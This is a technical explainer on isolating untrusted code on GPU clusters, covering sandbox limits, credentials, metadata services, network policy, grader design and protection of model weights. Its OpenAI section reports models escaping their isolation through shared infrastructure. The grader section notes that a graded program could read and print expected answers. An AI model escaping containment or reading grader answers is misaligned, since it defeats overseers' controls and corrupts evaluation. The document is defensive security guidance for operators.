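*M* is the time spent moving data between main memory and the GPU, and α is the share of it that overlaps with other work. *L* is the time spent sending calculations to the GPU, including waits between them. *Kᵢ* is the time that calculation *i* spends waiting and running on the GPU, and βᵢ is the share of it that overlaps with sending. *O* is the time spent on other work, mainly allocating and freeing memory.

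The clearest increase in *M* comes from confidential computing. The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so the CPU must first encrypt the data and copy it to a shared area. Transfers reached only about 3 GB per second, over a type of connection with a theoretical maximum of about 63 GB per second. The CPU could encrypt about 3.4 GB per second, which suggests that encryption was the bottleneck.

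*L* and *O* also grow, because sending work to the GPU and managing memory now involve extra steps outside the guest. Calculations on the GPU take about as long as before, since the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. But programs that use unified memory slow down drastically, because the system must encrypt pages whenever they move between the CPU and the GPU.

Whether loading data slows a training job depends largely on the size of each batch. Suppose the GPU needs 200 milliseconds to process a batch and data arrives at 3 GB per second. A 60 MB batch loads in 20 milliseconds, so the script can have it ready before the GPU finishes the previous one. A 900 MB batch of video takes 300 milliseconds to load, so the GPU has to wait.

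This also helps explain why Asad and Grunseid measured only a small slowdown for language models on B200 GPUs. The weights stay in GPU memory, and each request moves little data. A job that repeatedly moves weights or training data between main memory and the GPU could slow down much more.

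## Credentials, data and network access inside the sandbox

People often defend a sandboxed job with an argument like this:

1. The researcher's code runs in a sandbox.
2. A sandbox stops code from reaching the host.
3. Therefore the model weights are safe.

The conclusion follows only if the code has to go through the host to get the weights, as it does when they belong to another job on the node and the sandbox gives no access to them. In the example fine-tuning job, the operator has mounted the base model's weights inside the sandbox, so a malicious package can read them with ordinary file operations, which gVisor or a microVM will carry out correctly. Removing the mount doesn't help if the job also holds a token that can download the same weights from storage.

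gVisor's own developers warn that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

### Escape or misuse of granted access

gVisor's developers decide whether an incident is a vulnerability by comparing what the code did with what the sandbox's configuration allowed. If code reads a host file that the operator never meant to share, or sends data out of a sandbox whose networking is off, gVisor has a flaw. If code reads a folder that the operator mounted, the developers call that intended behaviour, whatever the folder contains.

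If a package sends model weights to a stranger's server, the operator's network settings determine whether gVisor is at fault. If the operator had turned networking off, the theft reveals a bug that the gVisor project has to fix. But if the operator had left outgoing connections open, gVisor worked as designed. The mistake was the operator's, and updating gVisor won't prevent it from happening again.

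Hostile code might use a permitted connection to exploit a flaw in a database that many jobs share. The sandbox would still keep the code away from the host's kernel, but the code could take control of a database it was only allowed to connect to. Google Cloud places such services outside the sandbox boundary and tells operators to protect each one separately. An attacker who takes over a service can access whatever that service can reach, which may include the internet or other jobs' data.

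### The service-account token

Kubernetes puts a service-account token in every pod by default. Any code in the pod can read the token and use it to send requests to the cluster as that account. Depending on the account's permissions, the code might be able to list other jobs, start new ones or read stored passwords.

Most training scripts never need to contact the scheduler, so the simplest control is to leave the service account token out of the sandbox. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes a setting that does this. If the job needs a token for something else, such as storage, the operator can issue a narrow one. *KEP-1205*, the Kubernetes design proposal for these tokens, ties each one to a single pod, an expiry time and an audience, the service meant to accept it. A storage service that checks the audience will reject a token meant for the scheduler. Kubernetes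 also revokes a pod's credentials about a minute after the pod's deadline for shutting down.

A thief who copies a short-lived token can still download a lot of data before it expires. Over a 10-gigabit connection, a token that lasts an hour is enough to download 4.5 TB, which is more than the 4 TB of weights in a model with two trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. To protect the weights, the operator has to restrict what the token can open.

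Sometimes a program outside the sandbox can hold the credential instead. Ray, open-source software for running Python programs across many machines, has an experimental feature that starts gVisor sandboxes from private container images. The Ray process outside the sandbox logs in to the image registry, so the job never receives the password. But Ray checks credentials only when it downloads an image. Any later sandbox on that node can use the cached copy, so one team's job may be able to use another team's private image.

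### Weights and shared storage

A job can copy weights even from a read-only mount, so the operator can leave the mount out when the job doesn't need them. A job that tests a data loader, for example, could run with random weights. If a job needs a model's weights, the operator can mount only that model's folder instead of the directory that holds every model.

Encrypting the stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, but does little to protect them from the job, which receives them already decrypted.

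Shared storage lets hostile code read colleagues' files and leave harmful ones for them to open. The example job needs to read one dataset and write its own results, so the operator can mount the dataset read-only and give each job a separate results folder. A colleague who opens those results should still treat them as untrusted and prefer safetensors files to pickle.

Mounts also add to the attack surface. Google Cloud warns that the drivers connecting Kubernetes pods to storage run outside the sandbox, sometimes with privileged access to the host. A flaw in one of them could compromise the whole node, so Google Cloud recommends giving them as few permissions as possible.

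### The cloud metadata service

On a rented node, programs can ask the cloud's metadata service for details about the machine. The service often provides temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account too. A malicious package that reaches the service could get permissions that nobody meant to give the job, including access to weights that the operator had deliberately left unmounted.

Operators can block the metadata service's address with a network rule. On Amazon's cloud, Ray recommends requiring version 2 of the service with a hop limit of 1, so its replies can cross only one network link. They reach the node but not a pod behind the node's virtual network. The limit doesn't stop a pod that uses the host's network directly, because there is no extra link to cross. Google's managed service blocks sandboxed pods from the metadata in the node's operating system.

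A company's own DGX servers normally have no such service, but they have the management controllers described earlier, and a job should have no route to those either.

### The package mirror and the logging endpoint

A package mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of public packages, so jobs can install software without internet access. If the mirror fetches missing packages on request, it has an internet connection, and a flaw in it could let a job reach the internet. If jobs can also write to the mirror, hostile code could upload malicious packages for colleagues to install.

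Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that sandboxed agents don't need a caching proxy to install packages. They could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only location. A folder of files gives an attacker far less to exploit than a server does, but researchers would have to wait for each new package. A middle option is to give risky jobs a separate mirror that holds only approved packages and cannot fetch others. None of these would stop a poisoned release such as April's PyTorch Lightning if somebody approved it before it was known to be malicious.

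Hostile code can put stolen data in the error messages and training measurements that a job sends to the logging endpoint. A log that accepts a few megabytes a day is too small for a large model's weights but has room for an access token. If jobs can also read from the endpoint, the code may find passwords that a colleague's script printed by mistake. The operator can make the endpoint write-only, limit the size and rate of messages, and run a separate instance for untrusted jobs.

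A firewall rule that allows connections to an externally hosted logging service or to public cloud storage usually cannot distinguish the developer's account from one that an attacker has opened there. To block the attacker's account, the operator needs a proxy that examines each request or a private connection that reaches only the developer's account.

### Peer machines

The copies of the example job on different nodes have to exchange messages, and the software they use for this generally accepts messages from anyone who can connect. According to PyTorch's security policy, its distributed features accept connections from anywhere and carry out the work they receive without checks. A malicious package in a colleague's job could therefore run code in the example job by connecting to it. vLLM, a program for serving language models, uses the same PyTorch features for some of its traffic between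 nodes.

The NVD lists remote code execution through Ray's job submission interface as a vulnerability (*CVE-2023-48022*). Ray's developers call the report irrelevant because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. That is reasonable for a cluster where everyone trusts every job, but a network that carries untrusted jobs is not controlled in this sense.

According to Ray's *Security*, version 2.52.0 added token authentication, which can keep outsiders from submitting work. Ray still doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster, so its developers recommend separate clusters for jobs that need isolation. For the example job, the operator can allow connections only among its nodes. The RDMA network needs its own partition.

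A malicious package in one copy of the script can still attack the other copies, since they have to communicate. The operator can at least give every copy the same access.

### Denying outgoing traffic by default

Kubernetes allows all traffic to and from a pod unless the operator restricts it. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* shows how to block outgoing connections by default with a policy that selects every pod and permits none. The operator then adds a rule to allow each destination that a job needs. Permissions from all policies are combined, so one overly broad rule can allow connections that the narrower rules were meant to exclude.

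These policies have gaps that matter on a GPU cluster:

- They have no effect unless the cluster's network plug-in enforces them.
- A job can always connect to the node it runs on, so every service listening there needs its own protection.
- Most plug-ins don't apply pod rules properly to pods that use the host's network.
- A rule that denies everything is certain to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP, the common protocols for carrying data. Other kinds of traffic may still pass, depending on the plug-in.
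- Kubernetes policies cannot log blocked connections, so the operator needs another tool to notice that a job keeps trying to reach the internet.

Most jobs also need DNS, the service that turns names into network addresses. Hostile code can hide small amounts of data in the names it looks up. If the cluster's DNS server forwards those lookups to the internet, the data leaves with them. An operator can give untrusted jobs a DNS server that answers only for internal names.

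### OpenAI's requirements after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models got past their isolation through infrastructure that their sandboxes shared with other systems. OpenAI's new requirements, published in August, therefore cover networks and services as well as sandboxes.

OpenAI requires stronger isolation for untrusted code, including software that a model's output could compromise, such as a program that scores a model's answers. The company has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. It designed its network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service doesn't give an attacker access to the internet or to other internal networks.

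OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that high-risk or untrusted model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, in line with Bhardwaj's advice. Independent layers of network controls operate at the sandbox and in the wider cluster. High-risk jobs have no direct or indirect internet access and can use only a service that supplies cached web content. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these jobs can reach.

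A malicious package that escapes its virtual machine and becomes root on the node can switch off any firewall that runs there. The cluster's gateways still block its connections, as long as nothing on the node can change the gateways' rules. If one administrator account controls both the firewall and the gateways, and its password is stored on the node, the attacker can steal the password and defeat both. OpenAI says it has added controls to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

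Even with two layers, stolen data can leave through a permitted route. If the rules let a job send logs to an outside company, for example, both layers will let through any stolen data in those logs. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for intrusions, signs of data theft and unusual volumes of traffic.

The changes have delayed work at OpenAI. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, partly to harden its research systems. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, had yet to move to the new environments. OpenAI also restricted access to tools for Astra and strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights.

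### Separating untrusted code from the GPU

Much untrusted code doesn't need to run on a GPU node. An operator can put it in a CPU-only microVM and let it send requests to a separate service that controls the GPUs and holds the weights. The microVM needs no GPU driver, weights mount or RDMA card, so it can run on a small VMM such as Firecracker.

Keeping model weights behind a service helps only if the service limits what callers can send. A service that only accepts a text prompt of limited length and returns text is fairly easy to protect. If it also loads files from any path the caller names, or accepts Python objects in pickle format, the caller can read the service's files or run code in the service that holds the weights. The operator should also limit the number of requests, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation.

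**A grader for model-written Python.** In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a grader runs the model's programs to see whether they work. The model needs GPUs, but the programs usually don't. A guide from Ray shows one way to separate them on Kubernetes:

1. The operator creates one group of machines for Ray and another for sandboxes, and keeps several sandboxes ready.
2. A Ray process claims a sandbox, which normally takes less than 200 milliseconds.
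3. It sends the model's program to the sandbox and sets a time limit, which is five seconds in the example.
4. The program runs under gVisor. It has no service-account token and cannot make outgoing connections except for DNS, so it cannot reach the metadata service.
5. The Ray process receives the program's output and exit code, and deletes the sandbox when it has finished.

A hostile program in this design finds no weights and no credentials. Even if it escapes, it reaches a machine without GPUs.

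If the expected answers are in the sandbox, the program being graded can read and print them. A safer grader sends only the inputs into the sandbox and compares the results outside. It must also treat those results as hostile, for example by reading them as plain text.

The Ray process needs permission to create sandboxes. The guide gives this permission to the default service account, so other pods that use the same account would get it too. On a shared cluster, the operator should create a separate account for Ray.

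The sandbox also has to be separate from the program that starts it. Union.ai, which makes software for running AI workflows, warns that a sandbox in the same container as the task that launched it is not isolated from that task's secrets and cloud credentials. The company recommends a remote sandbox for production.

Suppose a researcher writes a custom GPU kernel to speed up part of a language model. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. The code has to run on a GPU, so a CPU-only microVM cannot test it. A GPU service could run it, but the service would then be executing a stranger's code on its own GPU. If the program running the kernel also held the weights in its GPU memory, the kernel might read them.

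The operator can keep an untrusted GPU kernel away from anything valuable. The researcher gets a virtual machine with a passed-through GPU, on a node that holds no important weights, and fills the model with random numbers of the right size. This is usually enough to measure the kernel's speed and compare its results with those of a slower version the researcher trusts. gVisor would also work for many CUDA kernels, but it would expose the host's driver. Once the kernel becomes part of a real training run, however, it has to work with the real weights.

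### Code that must read the weights

Fine-tuning and much research into how a model works internally require access to the weights, so for this work the operator cannot leave the weights unmounted or hide them behind a service that returns only text. The remaining options are to control which code enters the sandbox and how much data leaves it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that aims at protection from the most capable state attackers. It places every system that reads the most sensitive weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run there, and researchers cannot write or change code interactively. Experiments that haven't passed full human review run elsewhere, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

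Hardware at the enclave's edge also limits how fast data can leave. One of the example node's 800-gigabit network cards could send 1 TB of model weights in 10 seconds. At an illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 93 days. The limit slows theft even if nobody recognises the traffic as hostile.

A slow outbound link protects model weights only if they are much larger than anything the enclave has to send out. Loss curves and test scores are far smaller than the weights, but a fully fine-tuned model is as large as the original and would have to stay inside or leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible. A slow link gives little protection to small secrets, such as passwords or a short description of a new training method.

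Signing also has limits, because a signature shows that someone approved the code, not that the code is harmless. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen tokens to approve their own changes. The draft standard therefore calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights. It also notes that an attacker might get data out by combining several operations that were each authorised individually.

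Under these rules, the researcher in the example would first develop the fine-tuning script outside the enclave, using a small public model. The script and a fixed set of packages would then be tested and signed before running on the real weights. Someone who normally edits a script twenty times a day would find this very slow, so a developer is likely to reserve the process for its most valuable models. If a malicious package still passed the tests, it could read the weights and sabotage the fine-tuned model, but it would need about three months to send out a full copy of the weights.
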